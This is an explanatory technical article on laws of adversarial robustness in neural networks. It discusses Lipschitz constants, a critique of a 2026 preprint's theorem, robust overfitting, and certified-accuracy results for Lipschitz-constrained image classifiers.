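Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests that a smooth fit takes 1 to 10 million parameters, compared with only 60,000 under the older rule of one parameter per example.

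Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative". Nobody knows the right effective dimension, or what counts as label noise in a dataset where nearly every label is correct. They tentatively use the error of a good ordinary model, a couple of percent, as the noise level. The law also concerns training error and L in the Euclidean norm, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under an ℓ∞ adversary. To bridge this gap, they assume that a low robust test error implies both a low training error and a small L. But the earlier step function between two separated classes was perfectly robust with an L of 100, so low robust error does not always imply a small L.

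Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, would need between 10 and 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had between 100 million and 1 billion at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that these networks might simply have been too small. The estimate assumes an effective dimension of roughly 2,000, about a hundredth of the number of values in an image. But they also cite a study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would make nd only about 560 million. Some robust networks already had that many parameters.

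Two years later, the robust models had not grown to the predicted size. Wu and colleagues say that models with 10 to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly, and that CIFAR-10 takes about 1 million. They present this as evidence that about n parameters may be enough. However, they do not specify what accuracy or radius counts as a robust fit, and Bubeck and Sellke started from the view that good robust models for ImageNet did not yet exist. A weaker lower bound that holds for more distributions also does not show that fewer parameters are enough for any of them.

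### Other losses

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, not squared loss. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extend the law to a family of losses that contains both. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ and measures how far φ(y) lies above the tangent to φ at the prediction ŷ:

D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ⟨∇φ(ŷ), y − ŷ⟩

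If φ(y) = y², the label is 1 and the prediction is 0.8, this gives 1 − 0.64 − 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the squared loss.

For every loss in this family, the best prediction is the mean of the label given the input. The noise level is therefore the expected loss of that prediction and does not depend on the class of models. As before, the proof splits the loss into parts. One measures the distance between the model and the best prediction and cannot be negative. The others average to zero over the population, and only one depends on how the model's outputs vary from input to input. Isoperimetry limits that part for a single function, and a union bound extends the limit to the whole class.

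The bound is again of order ε·√(nd/p), apart from logarithms, but divided by the number of outputs, so it is ten times weaker for ten classes. For cross-entropy, L describes the predicted probabilities, not the raw scores, so rescaling the scores cannot make L arbitrarily small without changing the predictions. Das and colleagues must also assume that every class has at least some minimum probability at every input, and that the model's predicted probabilities stay away from zero. Clear photographs hardly fit the first assumption, since almost nobody would label an obvious truck as a frog.

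### Classifiers with discontinuous outputs

A classifier's decisions jump from one class to another, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. The L of the underlying scores depends on their scale. Von Berg and colleagues replace L with class stability, S, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to another class. For example, a classifier with its threshold at 0 has a class stability of 2 on the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3.

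Their main theorem limits how well a finite class of N classifiers can match random signs. It assumes isoperimetric inputs, log N of at least n, some regularity of the decision regions, and a class stability above S for every classifier in the class. The Rademacher complexity is then at most a constant times the largest of three terms:

1/√n,  (√c/S)·√(log N/(nd)),  2·exp(−dS²/(8c))

A larger S reduces the second and third terms. The proof uses the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its Lipschitz constant L is 1, so isoperimetry applies to it even though the decisions change abruptly at the boundary. The absolute value of this distance is close to S at nearly every input, and few inputs lie near the boundary, where a tiny perturbation changes the decision.

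A law of robustness follows from this bound. Let R be the lowest error that any classifier in the class has on the population, and suppose that one of them has a training error of at most R − ε. With high probability, its class stability is then at most of order

(1/ε)·√(log N/(nd))

or, if this is larger, of order √(log(1/ε)/d). In this result, log N plays the part of the number of parameters. A class with about n parameters can therefore overfit only with a stability of order 1/√d, and a constant stability requires about nd parameters, as in the original law.

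Extending the result to continuous parameters requires a stronger measure than class stability, because a tiny change in a parameter can reverse every decision. For example, this happens with the score w·tanh(x) when w changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant L. For two classes, this is the average safe radius that a Lipschitz certificate gives. It is never larger than the class stability, and it follows a similar law.

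They trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated class stability as the average size of the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation that their attacks found. On CIFAR-10, stability and the ratio of score to L both increased with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. The weight norms did not follow this pattern. Stability also increased with size for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and for MNIST networks whose units output only two values, to which the L of the scores does not apply.

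These results agree with the law but do not test its formula, because the theorem gives an upper bound on stability, not the value that training will reach. The fully connected networks were poor classifiers on CIFAR-10, with test accuracy around 50%. The stability estimates have errors in both directions. A successful attack may overestimate the distance to the boundary, while inputs on which every attack failed were assigned a distance of 2, the largest radius tried. These failures occurred mainly in the largest networks.

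Another experiment varied the isoperimetry by changing the variance of normally distributed inputs with 784 dimensions. When the variance was small, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as on the image datasets. When the variance was large, which weakens the concentration that the theorem relies on, stability did not rise steadily, and it fell in the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues caution that confirming this pattern would take more widths and more complex datasets.

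## The 2026 theorem linking radius, Lipschitz constant and the robust gap

The laws of robustness relate clean training error to the Lipschitz constant L, but they do not include an adversary or bound the robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke called the interplay between training error, L and robust generalization error "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter*, a 2026 preprint by Mandal and colleagues, addresses it with a theorem that also includes the perturbation radius ρ. The theorem shows that an overfitted model, whose training error is below the noise level σ², has a robust gap if Lρ is small, and derives a minimum L from that gap.

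### Two versions of the preprint

The preprint comes mainly from Ashoka University and the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata. The February 2026 version stated that a low robust generalization error requires the Lipschitz constant L to lie in a certain range, and it related the allowed perturbation to the order of L. It also included an MNIST experiment and claimed to have solved Bubeck and Sellke's problem.

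A revision available in June 2026 drops the experiment, the claim of a solution and the statement about the range. Mandal and colleagues now say the work "takes a step towards" unifying the two notions of robustness, and they list experiments as future work. The conference checklist at the end still mentions experiments with cross-entropy loss.

The revision's new main conclusion is that the minimum L of an overfitted model is of order n^(1/d) for the whole class of Lipschitz functions. For a smaller class of functions with limited robust loss, the order also depends on ρ. The formulas behind this conclusion still contain a lower and an upper limit on L, so we can check whether the range between them is related to low robust error.

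### Why an overfitted model has a robust gap

Suppose a model's clean training error is at most σ² − ε, and let s be √(σ² − ε). An adversary can increase the distance between output and label by at most Lρ, so the robust training error is at most (s + Lρ)². The robust test error is at least σ², because no function has a lower clean error on the population and an adversary cannot reduce it. Subtracting one from the other gives

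robust gap ≥ σ² − (s + Lρ)²

The right-hand side is positive only if Lρ is below σ − s. For example, if σ² is 0.04 and ε is 0.02, then σ is 0.2, s is about 0.141 and the threshold for Lρ is about 0.059. At a radius of 0.1, the bound is informative only if L is below about 0.59. It guarantees a gap of 0.02 if Lρ is 0, and a gap of about 0.011 if Lρ is 0.03.

The threshold rises as the model overfits more. It also equals ε/(σ + s), which is about ε/(2σ) when ε is small. It is about 0.005 when the training error is only 0.002 below the noise level, and it reaches σ, or 0.2, when the model fits every label exactly and s is 0.

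A simple example explains the threshold. Suppose a coin toss sets each label to −0.2 or +0.2, whatever the input. The best model outputs 0 everywhere and has a squared error of 0.04. An overfitted model adds a small cone at each training input, 0.059 high and pointing towards the label. It misses each training label by 0.141 instead of 0.2, which halves the squared error on the training set. An adversary who can move the output by 0.059 can bring it back to 0 and cancel this advantage.

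The following values are for a perturbation radius of 0.1 and training inputs at least 1 apart. We also assume that very few new inputs lie on a cone or within 0.1 of one, so the cones hardly affect the test error.

| Model | Clean training error | Robust training error | Robust test error | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 0 everywhere, L = 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Cones with L = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.026 | about 0.04 | about 0.014 |
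| Cones with L = 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.033 | about 0.04 | about 0.007 |
| Cones with L = 0.6 or more | 0.02 | 0.04 | about 0.04 | about 0 |

For the cones with L = 0.2 and L = 0.4, the gap is about as small as the bound allows, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

### From the gap to a minimum Lipschitz constant

The earlier upper bound on the robust gap is C·(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3, where D is the diameter of the input space and we leave out terms of order 1/√n. An overfitted model must satisfy this bound and the lower bound at the same time:

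σ² − (s + Lρ)² ≤ C·(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d)

If L is too small, the left-hand side is larger than the right-hand side. Since σ² − s² = ε, we can rearrange the inequality into a quadratic in L:

ρ²L² + B·L ≥ Δ

with B = 2ρs + CD·n^(−1/d) and Δ = ε − C·n^(−1/d). The left-hand side grows with L, so L must be at least the positive root. If Δ is positive, this means

L ≥ 2Δ / (B + √(B² + 4ρ²Δ))

With a radius of 0, B is CD·n^(−1/d) and the bound becomes Δ·n^(1/d)/(CD). It grows as n^(1/d), like the law that Wu and colleagues proved for models of any size. With a fixed positive radius and a growing sample, Δ approaches ε and B approaches 2ρs. The square root then approaches 2ρ√(s² + ε), which is 2ρσ, and the bound levels off at

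ε / (ρ(σ + s)) = (σ − s)/ρ

This limit is the threshold for Lρ divided by ρ.

The constants make the preprint's version of the bound very weak. Its proofs imply that C is at least about 800 in three dimensions, so for an ε of 0.02, Δ is positive only if there are more than 60 trillion examples. In 12 dimensions, C is at least about 600, and even with an ε close to 1, a positive Δ requires about 10^33 examples.

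We can avoid part of this problem by writing each Lipschitz function as a constant plus a function that is 0 at a chosen input. The constants add only a term of order 1/√n to the Rademacher complexity, so a multiple of LD can replace 1 + LD in the bound. Δ is then ε minus terms of order 1/√n, which is positive for much smaller samples. The large constant in front of L remains, so the minimum L is still tiny at realistic sample sizes.

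The following values show the shape of the improved bound in three dimensions. They use σ² = 0.04 and ε = 0.02, set CD to 1, and leave out the terms of order 1/√n.

| Examples n | Minimum L at ρ = 0 | Minimum L at ρ = 0.01 | Minimum L at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 2 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 4.7 | 0.57 |
| 1 trillion | 200 | 5.7 | 0.58 |
| Limit for large n | no limit | 5.9 | 0.59 |

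### Why the radius only weakens the bound

The lower bound on L levels off at a positive radius, but the L that overfitting requires does not. All three columns of the table describe the same models, those with a clean training error of at most 0.02, a condition that doesn't depend on the radius. With a million examples, such a model needs an L of at least 2 on these simplified constants, whether or not someone later attacks it with a radius of 0.1. The 0.47 in the last column is therefore a correct but weaker lower bound.

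In the full theorem, too, including the radius adds no new restriction on L. A model that meets the theorem's conditions at some positive radius also meets them at a radius of 0, because clean losses are never larger than robust losses, and the bound at 0 is always the strongest.

The radius appears in the bound because the theorem assumes only a good fit to the clean training inputs. The proof must allow for an adversary who raises the training error from s² to as much as (s + Lρ)². Suppose instead that the robust training error is at most σ² − ε. The robust test error is still at least σ², so the gap is at least ε at any radius. The quadratic then reduces to

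ε ≤ C·(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d)

and L must again be of order n^(1/d) or more, with no dependence on ρ.

### Why the range does not imply low robust error

For an overfitted model, the bound at radius 0 requires L to be at least about ε·n^(1/d)/(CD). The lower bound on the gap is positive only if L is below ε/((σ + s)ρ). These limits give a range for L whose lower end rises with the sample size and whose upper end falls as the radius increases.

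This also ties the radius to the order of L. The factor ε cancels when we compare the two limits, and the range is non-empty only if

ρ < CD·n^(−1/d)/(σ + s)

The largest possible radius is therefore of order n^(−1/d), which is also the typical distance between neighbouring training inputs if they are spread evenly.

However, in this range the theorem proves that an overfitted model has a robust gap. Above it, the theorem gives no information about the gap. Neither case implies a low robust error, whichever meaning of "robust generalization error" we choose.

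Suppose the term means the robust gap. An overfitted model can have a gap of at most τ only if

L ≥ (√(σ² − τ) − s)/ρ

In the cone example, a gap of at most 0.01 requires L to be at least 0.32. A small gap therefore requires L to be above a limit that depends on the radius, whereas the range keeps L below such a limit. In the table of cone models, the gap disappears as L rises from 0.2 to 0.6 because the robust training error rises to 0.04 while the robust test error stays about the same.

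Robust generalization error can also mean the robust test error. If the target has Lipschitz constant K, its own robust test error is at most (σ + Kρ)², which is 0.0625 for K = 1, ρ = 0.05 and a noise level σ² = 0.04. K stays fixed as the number of examples n grows, so any limit that grows as n^(1/d) eventually exceeds it. Overfitting therefore requires an L of order n^(1/d), but low robust test error does not. In the coin-toss example, the best model has an L of 0 and the lowest possible robust error at every radius.

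### Whether localization changes the order

Mandal and colleagues attribute the dependence on the radius to localization, a technique that measures the complexity of part of a class instead of the whole. They keep only functions whose squared robust loss averages at most r over the population. For these functions, the bound on the Rademacher complexity is a constant times

(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d) + √(r/n)

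They suggest that the full class is so large that perturbations make no visible difference to the order, and that the difference appears when we look at the functions a training algorithm might reach.

The formula does not support this explanation. The robust loss of any model averages at least σ², and the average of a square is never below the square of the average. The smaller class is therefore empty unless r is at least σ⁴, which is 0.0016 for a noise level σ² of 0.04. Robust losses never exceed 4 here, so an r of 16 keeps every function.

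The choice of r has little effect on the bound. The term √(r/n) lies between σ²/√n and 4/√n, and for d ≥ 3 both shrink faster than n^(−1/d). With 60,000 examples, 4/√n is 0.016, while n^(−1/d) is 0.026 in three dimensions and 0.40 in 12. Setting r to 16 recovers the full class and still gives the same quadratic inequality, with the same dependence on ρ.

The preprint by Mandal and colleagues reaches a different order for the full class because its proof drops the Lρ term from its lower bound on the complexity of the robust losses. Keeping that term and combining the bound with Wu and colleagues' upper bound, which is proportional to L·n^(−1/d), gives the quadratic again. The proof instead concludes directly that L is of order n^(1/d). This is true, because the case with a radius of 0 implies it, but it does not follow from the preprint's inequality at a positive radius. The apparent difference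 between the full class and the smaller one comes from this step.

Localization can improve bounds for simpler classes, such as linear models with few parameters. It doesn't improve the order here because Lipschitz functions can fit noise using bumps that are only about L·n^(−1/d)/2 high. When n is large, a function with such bumps stays close to the best prediction, so it has almost the same loss and remains in the smaller class used in localization. The condition on r also concerns the population loss and does not involve a training algorithm.

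The same levelling off follows from Bubeck and Sellke's upper bound on the clean gap, which is of order L·√(p/(nd)) for isoperimetric inputs and a model with p parameters. An adversary replaces each function with its upper and lower envelopes, which have the same L, and this at most doubles the number of functions. If two models differ by at most some amount everywhere, so do their envelopes, which means a grid of parameter values still approximates the whole class. The robust gap is therefore at most of the same order at any radius, apart from logarithms and a term of order 1/√n.

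Combining this with the lower bound on the gap gives another quadratic. At a radius of 0, its solution is of order ε·√(nd/p), which matches the original law of robustness up to a factor that depends on the noise level. At a positive radius, the solution levels off at (σ − s)/ρ for large n, like the bound without parameters. This limit comes entirely from the lower bound on the gap, so any upper bound proportional to L that shrinks to zero as the sample grows would give the same limit.

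### When a model can fit noise under attack

A model fits noise robustly if its robust training error is below σ² − ε. Whether this is possible depends on how close the training inputs are to each other.

As with separated classes, a function can equal the right label throughout every ball of radius ρ if differently labelled training inputs are more than 2ρ apart. If the labels are ±0.2 and the closest differently labelled inputs are g apart, the smallest L that allows this is 0.4/(g − 2ρ). When g is 0.5, L must be at least 0.8 without an adversary, 1.3 at a radius of 0.1 and 4 at a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 0.25, the closest balls touch and no function can equal both labels at the shared point. The required L increases with the radius, unlike the minimum in the preprint, which decreases.

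Evenly spread samples allow the largest perturbation radius. Wu and colleagues note that n inputs in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 can all be at least n^(−1/d) apart. A function can then fit any labels robustly as long as the perturbation radius is below half that distance. For 60,000 examples, half the distance is about 0.013 in three dimensions and 0.2 in 12.

Larger radii can create conflicts between training inputs. If two inputs with labels −0.2 and +0.2 are at most 2ρ apart, an adversary can perturb both to the same point, and their robust losses average at least 0.04, the full noise level. In this example, two inputs have different labels only half the time, so if such close inputs came only in pairs, a model could still fit some of the noise.

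Larger groups leave less noise to fit. Suppose m training inputs all lie within ρ of the same point. The adversary can move all of them there, and the best single output is the mean of their labels. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, the average loss in the group is then at least σ²·(1 − 1/m) in expectation. We can divide the input space into N cells so that every point of a cell lies within ρ of the cell's centre. Adding up the groups gives

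expected robust training error ≥ σ²·(1 − N/n)

This holds even for the function that fits the sample best, however steep it is. On average, a model can therefore reach a robust training error of σ² − ε only if n is at most Nσ²/ε.

For a three-dimensional cube with sides of 1 and a radius of 0.1, 729 cells are enough. At a noise level of 0.04, the robust training error cannot be halved on average with more than about 1,460 examples. With 60,000 examples, the expected robust training error is at least 0.0395. In 12 dimensions, the same construction needs about 10^15 cells, so it places no restriction on samples of any realistic size.

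The number of cells grows in proportion to (1/ρ)^d, so the largest radius at which a model can robustly fit a fixed part of the noise is of order n^(−1/d), the same order as the spacing in an evenly spaced sample. At a fixed radius, robust overfitting becomes impossible at any L once there are enough examples. Overfitting the clean inputs may remain possible, but it requires an L that grows at least as fast as n^(1/d). The constant limit of (σ − s)/ρ describes neither kind of overfitting.

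CIFAR-10 is far less crowded than this at common perturbation radii, and the network Schmidt and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly under attack.

Wu and colleagues suggest adding coordinates to the inputs of a very large dataset to spread them out, which can allow a flatter function to fit the labels. But if the added coordinates contain no information about the labels, the noise level stays the same, and the robust test error still cannot fall below it.

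### The conditions that the lemmas do support

The lower bound on the gap holds for every input distribution and every sample size. It implies that a low robust training error is misleading for an overfitted model with a small Lρ. Applying this to real data requires an estimate of the noise level, which is rarely available.

The bound does not show how far the robust test error exceeds σ². For that, we can use the earlier upper bound on the robust test error. It gives a sufficient condition for an error of at most τ, again leaving out terms of order 1/√n:

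(√clean training error + Lρ)² + C·(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d) ≤ τ

The condition requires low clean training error, which sets a lower limit on L if the target is not flat. This limit depends on the target and does not grow with n, unlike the lower limit in the claimed range.

Suppose a model with an L of 1 has a clean training error of 0.04, equal to the noise level, and we can tolerate a robust test error of 0.07. At a radius of 0.05, the first term is 0.0625, which leaves 0.0075 for the gap. If we use LD instead of 1 + LD and set CD to 1, keeping the gap that small takes about 2.4 million examples in three dimensions. At a radius of 0.06, only 0.0024 is left, which requires about 72 million examples. Above a radius of about 0.065, the first term alone exceeds the tolerance, so the condition fails for any sample size.

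An important part of Bubeck and Sellke's problem remains open. These inequalities apply to a model once we know its training error and its L, but we cannot use them to predict which combination of the two a training algorithm will produce.

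## What trained networks show

The theory does not predict the Lipschitz constants L and the errors that training produces, but experiments can measure them. Some experiments measure L without an adversary, while others vary the perturbation radius ρ without measuring L. Experiments on networks built to have an L of at most 1 come closest to varying ρ while L stays fixed.

### The MNIST test of the scaling laws

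In the February 2026 version of their preprint, Mandal and colleagues compared two predictions for how L grows. The first is √(nd/p), for models with p parameters and isoperimetric inputs. The second is n^(1/d), for models of any size. They trained 100 convolutional networks on MNIST, one for each combination of ten training-set sizes n (1,000 to 10,000) and ten widths of one layer (25,000 to 2.4 million parameters in total). They stopped training once the test loss had not improved for ten passes through the data, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

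They then passed each network's ten scores through the tanh function, which maps them to values between −1 and +1. For every pair of training images and every class, they divided the difference between the two outputs by the Euclidean distance between the images. If two images are 5 apart and their outputs for one class are 0.9 and −0.9, the ratio is 0.36. The largest ratio is a lower bound on L, because the network may be steeper between points outside the sample.

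Fitting L = C·n^α·p^β gave α = 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.212) and β = 0.03 (0.006 to 0.055).

| | Change in L when n grows tenfold | Change in L when p grows 97-fold |
|---|---|---|
| √(nd/p) | × 3.2 | ÷ 9.8 |
| n^(1/d) with d = 10 | × 1.26 | none |
| n^(1/d) with d = 12 | × 1.21 | none |
| Fitted formula | × 1.44 | × 1.15 |

Mandal and colleagues concluded that the results are much closer to n^(1/d), assuming a d of 10. This is true, but the interval for α excludes 0.1 as well as 0.5. An α of 0.16 would require a d of about 6, and if d can be chosen after the fit, n^(1/d) can match almost any slow growth. The fitted formula also explains only 31% of the variation in the logarithm of L.

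A tenfold range of n is enough to detect growth as fast as √n, which doubles when the sample quadruples, but it is far too small to identify a slow rate. Doubling n^(1/10) takes 1,024 times as many examples, and doubling n^(1/12) takes 4,096 times as many. Starting from 1,000 images, the latter would require about 4 million, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. Mandal and colleagues stopped at 10,000 images because the method compares every pair, which at that size means about 50 million comparisons.

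The measured value may depend more on the images than on the network. Two tanh outputs differ by at most 2, so if a network's outputs are close to ±1 on every training image, the largest ratio is about 2 divided by the smallest distance between two images of different classes. This would explain why the number of parameters made so little difference. It could also explain the growth with n, because a larger sample contains closer pairs. For classes that touch in a d-dimensional space, the closest of roughly n² pairs is about n^(−2/d) apart, so the measured value would grow as n^(2/d). For d = 10, the exponent is 0.2, which lies inside the interval. This explanation is speculative, because the outputs may not all be close to ±1, and if the classes are separated, the distance between them cannot fall below a fixed positive value.

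The tanh function can also distort the measured L. The measured L was 0 for five of the narrowest networks, which Mandal and colleagues left out of the fit. They suspect that most of the scores were so negative that tanh turned them into values near −1. Adding the same constant to all ten scores changes neither the decisions nor the cross-entropy loss on those scores, but it can push the measured L towards 0.

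Even a clear mismatch would not refute either law, because the laws give a minimum for the true L and the measured value is also below the true L. If a law requires L to be at least 0.5 and the measured value is 0.3, the true L may still be 2. The laws also assume a training error below the noise level, which a stopping rule based on test loss does not guarantee. The experiment involved no adversary, so it cannot test the claim that low robust error requires L to lie in a certain range.

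### Measured slopes of ordinary and robust networks

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The first is an ordinary ResNet-56 with no limit on L. Its margin is 10.2 at the image but drops to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, a fall of about 146 per unit of distance, which implies an L of at least 146/√2, or about 103. The second network has an L of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24 at this image, so its margin is only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. The ResNet-56 has a margin 30 times as large, yet a perturbation less than a third as long as the second network's certified radius is enough to change its prediction.

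Yang and colleagues compared the local Lipschitz constants of classifiers trained with different methods. Three methods produced the smoothest and most robust classifiers: adversarial training; TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images; and robust self-training, which can also learn from unlabelled images. This supports the prediction that robust networks have small local constants, but the training methods partly account for the link. An attack succeeds only if the output changes enough within the radius, so training against attacks tends to flatten the network near the training images.

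Networks trained with the same three methods generalized poorly to test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test results and often also lowered the local Lipschitz constant. However, robust self-training did not fully close the gap, particularly when it used only labelled images. Among these networks, those with a small local constant tended to be robust but did not necessarily generalize well.

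Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2019 study of more than 40 complexity measures. Many measures based on the size of the weights did not track generalization, and some were negatively correlated with it. The margin was one of the few measures that tracked it consistently.

For ordinary networks, upper bounds on L are much less informative than these measured slopes. Brau and colleagues call one such bound, the product of the layers' constants, "overly pessimistic". Some published constants for individual functions are also too high. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for the softmax function, although earlier papers gave 1 for both. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 would by itself make the product about a million times too large.

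A computed Lipschitz bound can also be too low, which is worse for a certificate. Many programs use the power method to estimate how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and its estimates approach the true value from below. If it stops early and gives 0.9 instead of 1 for each of 20 layers, the product of the estimates is 0.12 instead of 1, and the certified radius is about eight times too large. Gram iteration avoids this error because its estimates approach the true value from above.

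Such errors have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference program for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that found several exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius fooled the network on more images than the program had left uncertified.

### How the robust gap changes with the training radius

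Rice, Wong and Kolter documented robust overfitting in 2020. Tian's *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2025) reproduces their result for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training ended with a robust training error of almost 0 but a robust test error of 51.4%. With ordinary training that fits the clean images equally well, the clean test error is only about 4%.

Label noise can explain only a small part of this gap. If we count wrong decisions instead of squared errors, Mandal and colleagues' lower bound on the gap never exceeds the lowest possible clean error, which is at most about 4% on CIFAR-10. Subtracting that and the roughly 7% of attacked images whose labels no longer fit still leaves a gap of about 40 percentage points.

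*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* reports experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 8/255. The robust gap grew with the radius and was already large at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the gap also grew throughout training. Robust test accuracy on these datasets rose for the first 100 passes through the data and began to fall when the researchers first lowered the learning rate. It recovered slightly when they lowered the rate again at pass 150, then levelled off.

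In the earlier cone example, a larger Lρ made the gap smaller because the cones fitted only the clean training inputs. Adversarial training also fits the perturbed training images, which keeps the robust training error low at larger radii. The preprint's lower bound therefore gives little information about adversarially trained networks.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why a larger perturbation radius may do more harm. It assumes that the radius, ρ, is less than a third of the smallest distance between training inputs. A network that robustly fits a mislabelled training input must output the wrong label everywhere within ρ of that input. A new clean input gets the wrong label if it falls inside this ball, but an attacked input can get it from anywhere within 2ρ of the centre. Doubling a ball's radius in d dimensions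 multiplies its volume by 2^d, so if inputs are evenly spread, a memorised wrong label can affect 8 times as many attacked inputs as clean ones in three dimensions, and 4,096 times as many in 12.

According to the same paper, experiments suggest that training with a larger radius also increases the effective label noise. But robust overfitting is not inevitable. The paper proves that infinitely many networks reach an arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still have a good robust test error, so whether robust overfitting occurs depends on which solution training finds.

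The local Lipschitz constant does not seem to explain the gap by itself. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* attributes the growing gap to the Lipschitz constants of the loss's first and second derivatives. These describe how abruptly the slope changes as the input moves, which differs from how steep the output is, because a function can have a modest slope that changes direction at every step.

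Tian studied the attack itself by perturbing images against a network at successive stages of adversarial training, then training new networks on them. Images from later stages were harder to learn, and the new networks' test error closely followed the original network's robust gap. He attributes this to "local dispersion", which measures how differently the attack perturbs neighbouring inputs. The usual attack moves each pixel according to the sign of the slope. If the slope for a pixel is slightly positive in one image and slightly negative in a nearly identical one, the attack moves that pixel in opposite directions.

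Other researchers blame sharp minima of the training loss, label noise or memorization. Two of the explanations Tian reviews appear to conflict, because the cause is training examples with a high adversarial loss in one and those with a low adversarial loss in the other. He notes that the proposed remedies reduce the robust test error by only a few percentage points, so there may be several causes.

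### Robust gaps at a fixed Lipschitz constant

Networks with an L of at most 1 allow a more direct test of whether a large L causes the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* trained two such networks on CIFAR-10, one convolutional and one fully connected. Training took 3,000 passes over unaltered images, with a loss that favoured a margin of √2, enough to certify a radius of 1. The fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at this radius. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius.

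A large L cannot have caused this gap, because L never exceeded 1. The networks were also flexible enough to fit the training images robustly. With L fixed, the certified radius depends only on the margin, so the gap came from margins that were large on training images but small on many new ones.

More data reduces the problem slowly. In the same study, doubling the number of training images raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points, with computation held constant. More computation alone helped much less. The fully connected and convolutional networks performed similarly after long training.

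This slow improvement is roughly what the theory suggests. In 12 dimensions, the sampling term in Peng and Yang's minimax risk falls by about 9% when the sample doubles. Raising certified accuracy from 60% to 65% reduces the error from 40% to 35%, a relative drop of 12.5%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two errors are of different kinds.

The study also examined why robust classification needs more data. It split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

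| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

An ordinary network can learn a great deal from directions in which the images hardly vary, but a robust network cannot, because a small perturbation can erase these differences. The first 16 components are large enough to withstand an attack, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 97% certified accuracy on the training set using them alone. However, they are much less useful for classifying new images. Given the first 16 components and those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy and a robust network only 35%.

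Restricting L to 1 does not by itself prevent good accuracy on new images. The same architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 with another, but achieving both at once is difficult.

### Certified accuracy as the radius grows

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the highest certified accuracies to date for networks with an L of 1. Their network has orthogonal weight matrices, which training keeps orthogonal at every update. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the values sideways instead of using convolutions. The following CIFAR-10 results come from their comparison with earlier networks. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

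| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
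| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For the largest network, each additional 36/255 of radius lowers certified accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points. Because L is 1, the columns also show how the margins are distributed. A radius of 108/255 requires a margin of at least 0.60, which 55.8% of the test images reach. Another 12.8% have margins between 0.40 and 0.60, which is enough for a radius of 72/255 but not 108/255.

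Two networks with an L of at most 1 can lose accuracy at different rates as the perturbation radius grows. Between clean images and a radius of 108/255, the AOL network loses 23 points, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network trained without generated images loses 42. The AOL network has larger margins on many images but classifies fewer images correctly.

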